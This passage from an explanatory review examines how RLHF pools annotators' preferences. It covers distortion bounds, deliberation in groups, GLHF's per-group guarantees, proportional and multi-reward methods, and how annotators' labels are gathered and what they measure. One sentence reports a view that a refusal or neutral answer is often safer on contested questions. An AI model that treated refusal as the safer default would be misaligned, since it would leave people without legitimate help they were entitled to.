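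Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, also add up distances, but they pair people who disagree. For every two options, they match as many people as possible with someone who prefers the other option, and each matched pair reports the option with the smaller total distance. The tally adds these reports to everyone's individual votes. In the 60–40 example with 100 people, all 40 matched pairs report $b$, which wins by 80 to 60.

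With two options, this method has a distortion of 2. With more than two, a refined version of Copeland that uses only pairwise tallies achieves 3. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) proves that, without discussion, no deterministic rule restricted to such tallies can guarantee a distortion below 3.18. The best guarantee it establishes for these rules is 3.83.

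No deterministic rule that combines votes with pair discussions can guarantee distortion below 2. Suppose two thirds of people stand at $a$ and one third at $b$, so that mixed pairs are tied, and suppose those pairs settle on $b$. Moving the two thirds to the midpoint would leave every vote and every pair's report unchanged, so the rule would have to choose the same option in both cases. But $a$ is better by a factor of 2 in the first case, and $b$ is better by the same factor in the second. Groups of three could tell the cases apart, because two people at $a$ outweigh one at $b$, while two at the midpoint do not.

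### Pooling strength and changing minds

In the 60–40 example, the people near the midpoint agree to $b$ because they hardly care, but they still prefer $a$ and would choose it again if a developer asked them alone the next day. Discussion would have a more lasting effect if it made them more public-spirited. Even a small weight on everyone's welfare would lead them to choose $b$ on their own, because $b$ is much better on average. A developer who expects discussion to have this effect could collect individual labels afterwards, but one who expects it only to pool the strength of people's preferences has to record the groups' decisions.

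Discussion may also teach people something about their own interests. If it does, the original distances are the wrong standard, and Goel and Lee acknowledge that their results do not account for beliefs that change as people exchange information. Munagala and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed, arguing that discussions among a small sample hardly change the preferences of the wider population. That keeps the theorem applicable, but it also means that most people have not learned what the participants learned.

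Goel and colleagues do include a limited form of opinion change. Each member switches sides with probability $s$ times the other side's share of the total strength, and the group then adopts a random member's view. At $s=1$ this matches their version with chance, and at $s=0$ it is equivalent to polling one random person. In the 60–40 example with groups of three, $b$ wins once $s$ exceeds about 0.26. For any $s$ below 1, the upper bound stays above 1 even for very large groups.

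### When groups get it wrong

The guarantees depend on members being honest about how strongly they feel. Suppose the people near the midpoint pretend to stand at $a$. Two of them now outweigh one supporter of $b$, and groups of three report $a$ 65% of the time, more often than individuals would vote for it. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, each group of three follows its own majority. The majority of groups then always agrees with the majority of voters, and Copeland's distortion returns to 5. Goel and Lee, and Fain and colleagues, prove that honesty is an equilibrium in their processes on median graphs, but Goel, Goyal and Munagala have no such result. Exaggeration seems a minor worry for paid annotators with little to gain from the outcome, though they may also lack strong preferences to pool.

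Members' influence also has to follow the strength of their preferences. Goel and colleagues examine a case where influence grows only with the square root of that strength. The bound for groups of three rises from 2.31 to 2.98, and the bound for very large groups approaches 2 instead of 1. They acknowledge that some people are more persuasive than others and that some take their cues from a political party. If the most talkative member always decides, and talkativeness is unrelated to opinion, a group's label is no better than one person's. If confident people tend to favour the same option, the error is systematic and adding more groups won't remove it.

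Like public-spirited annotators, group members must be able to compare their own gains with other people's. This is easier in a group of three than across a whole population, but a group can consider only its own members.

The last point matters most when a minority has a great deal at stake. Suppose 20% of people would benefit enormously from $b$ and the other 80% slightly prefer $a$. In groups of three, 51.2% contain nobody from the minority, so $a$ wins, and there is no limit to how much better $b$ could be. The metric setting limits the loss, because nobody can favour $b$ by more than the distance between the two options. If the 80% are near the midpoint, people's total distance from $a$ is at most 1.5 times their total distance from $b$. In the college-application example, if only a fifth of annotators came from low-income families, most groups of three would include none of them and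 would leave out the Pell Grant. A developer could include someone from the minority in every group, but would first have to know which minority matters.

### The cost of a group label

A group label uses several people's time and yields one comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that one person compares two answers in a minute and three people need five minutes to agree. A group label then takes 15 person-minutes, as much as 15 individual labels. At these rates, labeling each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts once would take 550 hours of annotators' time with individual labels and 8,250 hours with group labels.

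If individuals choose without error, the extra time can be worthwhile, because more individual labels in the 60–40 example would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If they instead follow a Bradley–Terry model with β = 5 and utility equal to 1 minus distance, people near the midpoint choose almost at random, so $b$ already wins 70% of individual comparisons. About 22 of these labels reduce the standard error to half of $b$'s lead. Nine error-free group labels do the same, but they require 27 people and, at the assumed times, 135 person-minutes instead of 22. Group labels are therefore most useful where people who hardly care still choose consistently, for example because they always pick the tidier answer.

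Neither Goel and colleagues nor Munagala and colleagues proves anything about reward models fitted to noisy single comparisons. Both sets of results require enough reports on each pair of options to estimate which option groups favour. Goyal and Sarmasarkar cover noise in individual votes, as does *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, and Goel and colleagues suggest combining such noise with discussion in future work.

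The pooling rule is a further gap, because the bounds are for Copeland, whereas a fitted reward model ranks answers by Borda score. The following example is an original calculation, not a published theorem. There is a good answer $o$ and 99 near-copies of a bad answer at distance 1 from it, and $w$ is the copy that everyone likes best. 94.1% of people are at $o$, and the other 5.9% are about three quarters of the way towards the copies. A group of three chooses $w$ over $o$ only when at least two members come from the minority, which happens about 1% of the time. But $w$ beats the 98 other copies every time, while $o$ loses about 1% of its comparisons with each of them, which is just enough to give $w$ the higher Borda score.

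A reward model fitted to unlimited, error-free group labels would thus rank $w$ first, although $w$ is on average about 22 times as far from people as $o$. With individual labels, the factor could be as high as 199. Discussion reduces the loss considerably here, but a developer would also have to replace the reward model's method of pooling labels to get anything close to the guarantee of 2.78.

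## Experiments in which annotators' utilities are known

Nobody observes real annotators' utilities, so the theorems can only bound the welfare lost by pooling. An experimenter can measure the loss by starting from numerical ratings and treating them as utilities. For example, if someone rates two coffees 5 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings become utilities of 1 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training method receives only the information that this person prefers the first coffee. After the method selects a coffee to serve, the experimenter uses the ratings to calculate the distortion for this particular set of people, rather than the worst case over all possible sets.

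### One policy for overlapping groups

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth use this design to test their own training method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). NLHF's guarantee covers only the average over everybody, so a small group can end up with nothing. But a chatbot with user accounts often has information about each user from settings, custom instructions and stored memories, and it can answer different people differently.

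The groups can overlap, so a developer cannot simply run NLHF separately in each. A woman over 45 who works from home, for example, may belong to three groups but can receive only one answer. Making each combination of memberships its own group would remove the overlap, but ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, which would leave few comparisons for each.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery over answers for each group, within a shared KL limit, and gives each group a weight. It then learns from one user at a time:

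1. It mixes the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, in proportion to their weights and current learning rates.
2. It draws one answer from this mixture and another at random from the remaining answers, and asks the user to choose.
3. It scores the two answers. If the mixture gave the winner probability $a$ and the loser probability $b$, the winner scores $b/(a+b)$ and the loser $-a/(a+b)$.
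4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, then moves it back within the KL limit if necessary.
5. A group's weight rises if its own lottery has a positive average score, and falls if the average is negative.

For example, if the mixture gave the winner 10% probability and the loser 30%, the winner scores 0.75 and the loser −0.25. The mixture's average score is zero ($0.1 \times 0.75 - 0.3 \times 0.25$), so a group gains weight only when its lottery scores higher than the mixture. The final policy averages all the mixtures from training.

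The theorem limits how far any permitted lottery can beat this policy within any group. Let the margin be the rival's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With $m$ answers and $n$ comparisons expected from a group, the margin is, with high probability, at most

$$\varepsilon = 8\sqrt{y} + 8y, \qquad y = \frac{(m-1)\,H}{n},$$

for every group at once. Here $H$ is the KL limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and, much more slowly, with the total number of comparisons. The two-line lemma then turns each group's margin into a statement about utility. The group's average is at least $1/D(\beta)$ of what its own best permitted lottery would give it, minus $2\varepsilon/\beta$. With unlimited comparisons, every group therefore gets the factor $D(\beta)$ that NLHF guarantees only for the whole population. No method can guarantee a better factor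 if the groups reveal nothing about their members' preferences.

The guarantee for groups may not hold for the whole population. Suppose three types of user are equally common, and all of them value one answer at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first two types, and the other contains the last two. A policy that gives the good answer only to the middle type achieves half the best possible average utility in each group, but only a third of it in the population. A developer can prevent this by making the whole population one of the groups.

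### Groups whose members agree

The factor $D(\beta)$ allows for any amount of disagreement within a group, so it overstates the possible loss for groups whose members want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger result for these groups. A person's shortfall is the utility of their favourite answer minus the utility of what they receive. Shortfalls, like utilities, lie between 0 and 1, so the lemma also applies to them. With unlimited comparisons, the group's average shortfall is at most $D(\beta)$ times the smallest average shortfall that any single permitted lottery could achieve.

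Suppose a group's members would have an average utility of 0.90 if each received their own favourite, and 0.85 under the best single lottery. The smallest achievable shortfall from 0.90 is 0.05. At β = 4.6, the shortfall under GLHF is at most 0.117, so the group's average utility is at least 0.783 and GLHF's distortion is at most 1.09, well below the general bound of 2.34. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit lets the model always give it, the distortion approaches 1. A tight KL limit weakens this result because it can prevent the model from always giving that favourite.

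### Four coffees

The first test uses the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth set aside 375 of them to help choose groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. One group was everyone, and the others were people aged 45 or over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise between 1 and 4 (815), people with children (767) and people who mainly work from home (1,424).

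Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. The coffee they had rated higher always won, and a coin toss settled ties. The policy's KL divergence from a uniform lottery over the coffees was limited to 0.5, so it could serve any one coffee at most about 73% of the time. The experimenters trained on nine tenths of the respondents, measured utility on the rest, and repeated this over 100 splits with 50 training runs each. In every run they recorded the distortion for the worst-served group. The table gives the averages, along with those from a second study that used six written answers.

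| Policy | Coffees: worst-served group | Written answers: worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chances, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 22% less utility than its best permitted lottery would have given it. Under GLHF, the loss was about 7%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two distortions is 0.15 to 0.25.

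Serving the four coffees at random left the worst-off group better off than NLHF did. NLHF came very close to the best single lottery for the population as a whole, with a distortion of 1.005, but it did so by favouring coffees that suited some groups badly. Loosening the KL limit improved NLHF's results for the whole population but worsened them for older people, women and the less expert.

GLHF's distortion for everyone together was 0.992. It can be below 1 because the benchmark is the best single lottery, whereas GLHF can serve different people different coffees. GLHF's average utility was only about 1% higher than NLHF's, so in this study, giving groups different answers mostly changed who was served well.

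The study doesn't include RLHF, so it cannot show whether Borda-style pooling loses more than NLHF on real ratings. It also doesn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. The losses probably look larger than usual because the experimenters deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the population's. They had also explored the coffee data before choosing the groups, and they call both studies exploratory.

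The theorem for finite data guarantees almost nothing here. About 435 of the training comparisons came from people aged 45 or over. For this group, the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of 2.55 at 95% confidence, although no margin can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1, a win of 55% to 45%, would take about 1.35 million comparisons in total, and each training run used about 3,000. GLHF's good results are therefore evidence about how it behaves on these ratings, but they don't confirm the bound.

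### Six answers to one question

The second study is closer to language models, but no people took part. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" from 1 to 10. Four answers were correct and differed in technical detail and style. The other two were wrong, and one was that the sky reflects the oceans. The model rated each answer 104 times under each of 16 personas, which varied in age, education, technical background and taste in writing.

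Brodkey, Tamez and Roth built each simulated respondent from six ratings, one per answer, each requested separately under the same persona. They used 1,497 of these respondents. Giving every answer an equal chance did badly this time, with a distortion of 1.74, partly because a third of the probability went to the two wrong answers.

These data favour a method that uses groups, because the groups were defined by the same traits that the persona prompts named, such as a technical background. Group membership therefore probably predicts the ratings better than it would among real users. Respondents with the same persona differ only through randomness in the model's ratings, whereas real people with the same background may disagree consistently.

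Choosing pairs with the current policy, as in the steps above, helped a little in both studies. With randomly chosen pairs, GLHF's distortion was 1.09 for the coffees and 1.10 for the written answers. In the second study, choosing pairs with the policy took 674 comparisons to reach the same distortion that random pairs reached after about 1,350.

### Measured losses against the bounds

The main runs used noiseless comparisons. Distortion has no finite bound in that setting, but no trained policy in the table had a distortion above 1.4. The experimenters also simulated noisy comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the average distortion for GLHF's worst-served group when pairs were chosen at random.

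| β | Bound with unlimited data, $D(\beta)$ | Coffees | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.125 | 1.530 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.105 | 1.103 |
| No noise | none | 1.091 | 1.099 |

The measured distortions are far below the bound at β = 4 but above it at β = 0.5. This does not contradict the theorem, whose finite-data version adds an error term, but it shows that sampling error is the larger problem with so little data. At β = 0.5, a person with a utility difference of 1 between two options chooses the better one only 62% of the time. The written-answer study had about 90 comparisons for each of its 15 pairs, too few to measure such weak preferences well. In theory, noise lowers the worst-case distortion because it reveals how strongly people feel. Here the noise seems to have increased distortion more than that information reduced it.

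For NLHF at β = 4, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.27 for the coffees and 1.32 for the written answers. Both are below 2.07, although NLHF's guarantee doesn't cover subgroups.

Part of the gap between the measurements and the bounds comes from the experiments' small scale. The worst cases in the theorems rely on long lists in which one answer is worth far more than the rest. With four coffees and a cap of about 73% on each, even an equal lottery cannot have a distortion above about 2.9, whatever the ratings. A language model chooses among vastly more answers, and some of them could matter enormously to a few users. The low figures are good evidence that ordinary differences in taste do not produce the worst cases, but we can learn little from them about questions where a minority has much more at stake, as in the college-application example.

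The measurements also have the weaknesses of ratings. Someone who uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 has twice as much influence on the average as someone with the same tastes who only uses 3 to 5. The calculation also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that a rating of 1 means no utility. If the best lottery would average a rating of 3.8 and the policy averages 3.5, the distortion is 1.12 when a rating of 1 counts as zero utility, but 1.09 when the ratings themselves are used as utilities.

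The simulated comparisons follow each person's ratings, with at most a known kind of noise, so the experiments isolate the loss from pooling. They leave out any loss from people misjudging answers. Real annotators might choose differently when they see two answers side by side, and length or formatting may sway them.

### Giving each view its share

Researchers tried to protect minorities from pooled rewards before anyone measured distortion this way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that hidden disagreement would appear as spread in the scores. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. The related Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group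 with a smaller loss may still be far from the best result it could have had.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. Its goal is to give each answer a probability in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't determine this share, but they put an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the share can't exceed the answer's lowest win share against any one rival. The method assigns probabilities in proportion to these limits. For the five annotators in the opening example, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, which exactly match the shares of first choices. In general the limits add up to more than 100%, and the match is only approximate.

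Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and measured how often each policy's film beat a random one. They also measured proportionality by dividing each film's probability by its share of first choices and taking the lowest ratio. RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons and NLHF 77.1%, but both scored 0 on proportionality. Their method won 59.9% and scored 0.49, so every film's probability was at least about half its share of first choices. A setting that concentrates probability on the strongest films raised the win rate to RLHF's level, but proportionality fell to 0.

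RLHF was bound to do well on this win rate because it picks the Borda winner, the film that beats a random one most often. If each person's utility fell in equal steps from their favourite film to their least favourite, the win rate would closely track average utility, and the proportional policy would have a distortion of about 1.3. The experiment did not check this against actual ratings, so the real effect on welfare is unknown.

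The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated people. DPO won 86% of comparisons against the original model but gave at least one colour almost none of its proportional share. The new method won 62% and gave every colour at least 9% of its share. In a test with simulated groups that preferred different writing styles, the new method raised proportionality from 0.38 to 0.50 and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 supplied those comparisons and classified the outputs, which added noise to the measurements.

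### Keeping several reward models

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train several reward models and give each a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) require the weighted share of reward models that score one answer above another to equal the share of annotators who prefer it, a condition they call pairwise calibration. For the five annotators, a reward model with weight 60% that ranks A, B, C and another with weight 40% that ranks B, C, A match all three tallies exactly, which no single set of scores could do.

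They prove that a small set of reward models is enough. The number needed grows only in proportion to one over the target average squared error, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they add one model at a time and train each to correct the error left by the previous ones.

The tests used four datasets with several labels per comparison, ranging from 3,217 to 263,256 pairs. Human annotators labelled three, and automated scores provided the labels for the fourth. Sets of two to four models, all based on Llama-3-8B, often matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could if it predicted unanimous agreement with its ranking. The gains tapered off at around six models.

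That comparison somewhat favours the sets. On a pair that splits annotators 60–40, a single reward treated this way predicts 100–0, a squared error of 0.16, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict 60% exactly. The stronger reason to keep several models is that each can train its own language model, while optimising a single reward with little restraint concentrates the output on the top-scoring answer. Calibration also concerns only vote shares, which do not show how strongly people feel. The reward models need not correspond to real groups.

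### Whether this is still a single target

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways for a developer with several reward models to decide what each user sees. The system can show answers from all the models or merge those answers into one, use the model that best fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

The choice greatly affects average utility. In the first version of the opening example, always giving B yields an average of 0.94. Picking a model at random gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average of 0.74. If each annotator receives the answer from the model that fits them, everyone gets their favourite and the average is 1. In the second version, where two annotators hardly care, always giving A yields 0.60, random selection 0.40 and matching 0.64. Random selection represents people's views in proportion, but it often gives a person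 an answer someone else wanted. Matching can beat any single answer, but it requires information about the user.

GLHF takes the matching approach, and its policy is a single target only in a limited sense. It trains one policy for everyone, but that policy maps a user's groups to a lottery, so there is no longer one ranking of answers for the whole population. Within each group, GLHF pools comparisons much as NLHF does, so people who differ from the rest of their group can still lose out. The developer also chooses which groups count, and a minority the developer doesn't list gets no guarantee of its own.

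A developer could go further and treat each person separately. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a single model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. The paper assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model and that their reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The comparisons replace group labels, which helps when a user's preferences don't follow any recorded trait.

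Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small, partly because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and reinforce biases. They also point out that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions than an answer that mirrors the population's views. Some answers must also serve many people at once. For example, a city that drafts a public notice with a chatbot has to settle on one text for all its residents, however much they disagree.

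## How developers pool labels, and what the labels measure

In those experiments, every comparison followed a rating that the experimenters already had. Real comparisons come from people a developer has recruited, instructed and sometimes screened. Developers make these choices before they apply any pooling rule, and the choices affect whose preferences the pooled score reflects, or whether it reflects preferences at all.

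### What developers have documented

The best-documented pipelines date from 2019 to 2022. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) infers from the developers' papers what each developer wanted from its annotators.

OpenAI wanted annotators to judge as its researchers would. For the 2019 experiments where people picked the best of four answers, the researchers supplied instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. In a 2020 project on summarisation, they defined the best summaries as those that were good "according to our judgments". For InstructGPT, they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When screening applicants, they marked down anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

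In 2022, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few for very poor work. That year, DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice.

Xiao and colleagues noted that developers usually pay one person per comparison. With only one label, developers can't settle a comparison by vote, and the reward model partly averages conflicting labels on similar prompts. In many open datasets, each annotator also judges a different set of answers. Halpern and colleagues therefore had to look for datasets with at least two labels per answer for their work on pairwise calibration, and one they found had three to five.

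*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) says that when an item has several labels, developers usually train on the majority's choice and drop or downweight the most contested items. When developers drop contested items, the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts to score the items people disagree about most.

Some researchers drop weak preferences instead. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, rating one answer "much better", "slightly better" or about the same. The researchers built their reward model from only the 291 "much better" judgements out of 821, because the weaker ones had proved unreliable. This filter also affects welfare, since it gives more influence to people with more at stake. In the earlier example, where 70% of people mildly prefer $a$ and 30% strongly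 prefer $b$, the filter might keep only the labels for $b$, which has the higher average utility.

Less is publicly known about current commercial practice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues write in *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024) that companies with widely used products increasingly keep human feedback to themselves. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often give only a partial explanation of annotation choices, or none. The pipelines of 2019 to 2022 are therefore weak evidence about how developers train today's models.

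Outsiders can see two newer sources of labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that OpenAI trains reward models on the users' choices. Developers also use language models as annotators because they cost much less than people. In a check on 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found agreement of over 90% among language models and nearly 80% among people. A developer who relies on language models' labels would see less disagreement than there is among users.

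### How often annotators disagree

Lodoen and Orchard give agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's annotators and 63% for Anthropic's. OpenAI's screening might explain some of the gap, but these figures are second-hand and may not measure the same thing. Agreement also depends on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, although all the annotators had passed the attention checks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation on a scale with more than two options, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

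We would expect an agreement rate of 56%, only slightly above chance, if two thirds of people preferred one of two answers, because two randomly chosen people would then agree with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 \approx 0.56$. A rate of 80% corresponds to a majority of about 89%.

These rates reflect both differences between people and inconsistency within each person. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days after their first session and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. Two people with identical preferences and this much inconsistency would agree only 68% of the time. Low agreement between annotators therefore doesn't by itself show that their values differ.

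PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset, links every rating to a participant, so researchers can use it to study differences between people. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked for many of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects. Participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt and rated each answer with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Few participants judged the same material because they wrote their own prompts. When many people entered nearly the same prompt, such as "Does God exist?", their scores varied substantially.

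Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often people preferred each one's answers. The ranking depended on who took part. Counting only participants born in Asia moved one model down seven places, and counting only those born in Africa moved another up seven. Even random samples of 100 people gave noticeably different orders in the middle of the ranking. Kirk and colleagues chose that sample size because many early studies of human feedback used about that many people.

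Changing the pooling rule mattered less. The rankings from several rules had correlations of 0.8 to 1.0, though some models in the middle changed places. This suggests that a developer ranking models overall should worry more about recruitment than about the rule. But each ranking combines thousands of conversations on different subjects, so the result doesn't show whether the rule matters for a single contested prompt, which is the case the distortion theorems cover.

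Unlike comparisons, PRISM's scores record how strongly people feel, but people may use the scale differently. Kirk and colleagues imagine one participant who scores two answers 75 and 70, and another who scores them 5 and 20. Averaging the scores favours the second answer, but the answers tie if we first stretch each person's scores to the same range. The second participant might simply score harshly, or might belong to a community that all the models serve badly. In the latter case, stretching the scores would hide a real loss of welfare. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, although their ranking of the models stayed the same when they adjusted for how each person used the scale.

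### Labels without stable preferences behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether each label reflects a preference. They draw on six decades of research on surveys, in which people often answer questions they have no opinion about. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers call a non-attitude. Another participant gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They suspect this is a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A third possibility is a measurement artefact, such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the prompt.

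The examples come from the inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 pairs of PRISM ratings in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart. Most repeated ratings were close, however. Kirk and colleagues looked at all the cases where a participant rated an identical answer to an identical prompt, and found a median difference of one point and a mean of 5.8.

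Estimates of how common inconsistency is in PRISM also conflict. In the main analysis, scores differ by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 near-duplicate pairs, while an appendix gives 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, since up to four answers to each of 8,011 opening prompts would produce up to 48,066 such pairs. People are supposed to score different answers differently, so the 55% is poor evidence of unstable preferences.

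Better evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It contains three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent in meaning. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This evidence is limited because there are only three pairs and it relies on a single researcher's judgment of equivalence.

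### What filtering inconsistent raters does

In the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the pooled harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. To measure consistency, they divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same person. They then split the annotators at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and classified the prompt by majority, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm.

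Both numbers may overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so if the halves are equally large, dropping one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The appendix counts 17 prompts whose classification changes when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. It is unclear how the 18.6% was calculated from these counts. If it adds them together, dropping the less consistent half changes about 11% of classifications.

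The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. It measures how far ratings cluster by theme, not whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. An annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy at 5 and a stalker's request at 95 has a high variance within that theme because the two requests differ in harm.

People with high ratios also rated prompts as less harmful on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unstable labels. It could equally mean that the filter removes people with more permissive values, and so changes whose preferences the labels represent. They did not test whether filtering would improve a reward model, so for now the result is best understood as showing that the choice of raters changes harm labels.

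A pooled rule can tolerate some coin-flip labels if it has enough data. When 30% of the labels on every pair are random, an answer that would have won 60% of its comparisons wins 57%, and the Borda order stays the same. More data cannot correct labels that are all biased in the same direction by wording or presentation.

### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice can also create a preference where someone would have been content with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question with two right answers. The year of Malaysia's independence is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants saw three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. The prompts were mostly about value-laden situations, and three participants judged each of the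 107. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants.

Chua and colleagues found that 79% of prompts had two or more answers with majority support, and they conclude that choosing a single winner hides a consensus on other answers. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more answers with majority support. The overall acceptance rate is therefore enough to explain the 79%, which doesn't establish agreement on particular answers.

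Participants accepted two or three answers in 70% of their judgements. Picking a single winner may still lose little welfare, because two answers can serve everyone about equally well. Welfare is lost when some people would accept only the answer that the model no longer gives.

When both answers are acceptable, annotators may choose between them based on features such as formatting. In PRISM, answers with numbered lists scored 7.2 points higher on average than otherwise similar answers, and refusals scored 9.0 points lower. Such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and a list may be more useful. But if people who hardly care about the content always choose the list, the guarantees for noisy comparisons no longer hold.

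### Three roles for annotators

Whether distortion is the right measure depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

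| Role | What disagreement is | Pooling that fits | Is distortion relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Error | A single yes-or-no label is usually enough | No |
| Evidence about facts | Error | Majority of competent judges | No |
| Evidence about preferences | Part of what the developer wants to measure | The share of people on each side | Yes, if the aim is average utility |
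| Authority | A dispute to settle fairly | Majority rule is a common starting point | Only as one consideration |

Coyne puts OpenAI's early pipelines in the first row. If InstructGPT's annotators were standing in for the researchers, the target was the researchers' judgement, not the annotators' average utility. The usual assumption behind the reward model, that all annotators are estimating the same scores with some error, is then reasonable, and one can test the pipeline by checking how well the labels predict the researchers' judgement. Users may still be badly off if the researchers misjudge what is good for them, but no pooling rule can correct that.

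Distortion is also irrelevant to a question such as whether a stated drug dose is correct. The correct dose doesn't depend on anybody's preference, so it doesn't matter that majority labels discard information about strength of preference. If each of five independent annotators is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

The theorems describe labels used as evidence about preferences, and even then, what the labels measure depends on how the question is worded. If a developer asks whether most people would find an answer offensive, annotators guess how others would react, and the pooled labels no longer measure how much each annotator would gain or lose. In one dataset, OpenAI avoided this ambiguity by asking annotators separately for their personal rankings and their rankings for the world.

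Under the authority role, Coyne compares annotators to a small legislature. Their authority depends on their being a random or representative sample, and on the developer agreeing to be bound by their decisions. A majority decision can be legitimate even if another option would have given higher average utility, just as an election result stands when the losers cared more. The voting axioms suit this role better than distortion does. Under this role, developers also may not dismiss annotators for disagreeing with the designers.

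Actual pipelines mix these roles. InstructGPT's developers told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whose understanding of those words to apply. One annotator might have followed company policy and another a personal view. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain low agreement rates. He recommends separate pipelines for separate questions, using, for example, the designers' judgement for a chatbot's tone, community preferences for offensiveness, and a representative body for political controversies. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each pipeline when their results conflict.

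The distortion theorems are therefore a fair test of a developer who claims to serve people's preferences on average, but not of the pooling step in a pipeline meant to reproduce the developer's own policy. Users could still reasonably object to that aim.

### Consequences for the theorems' assumptions

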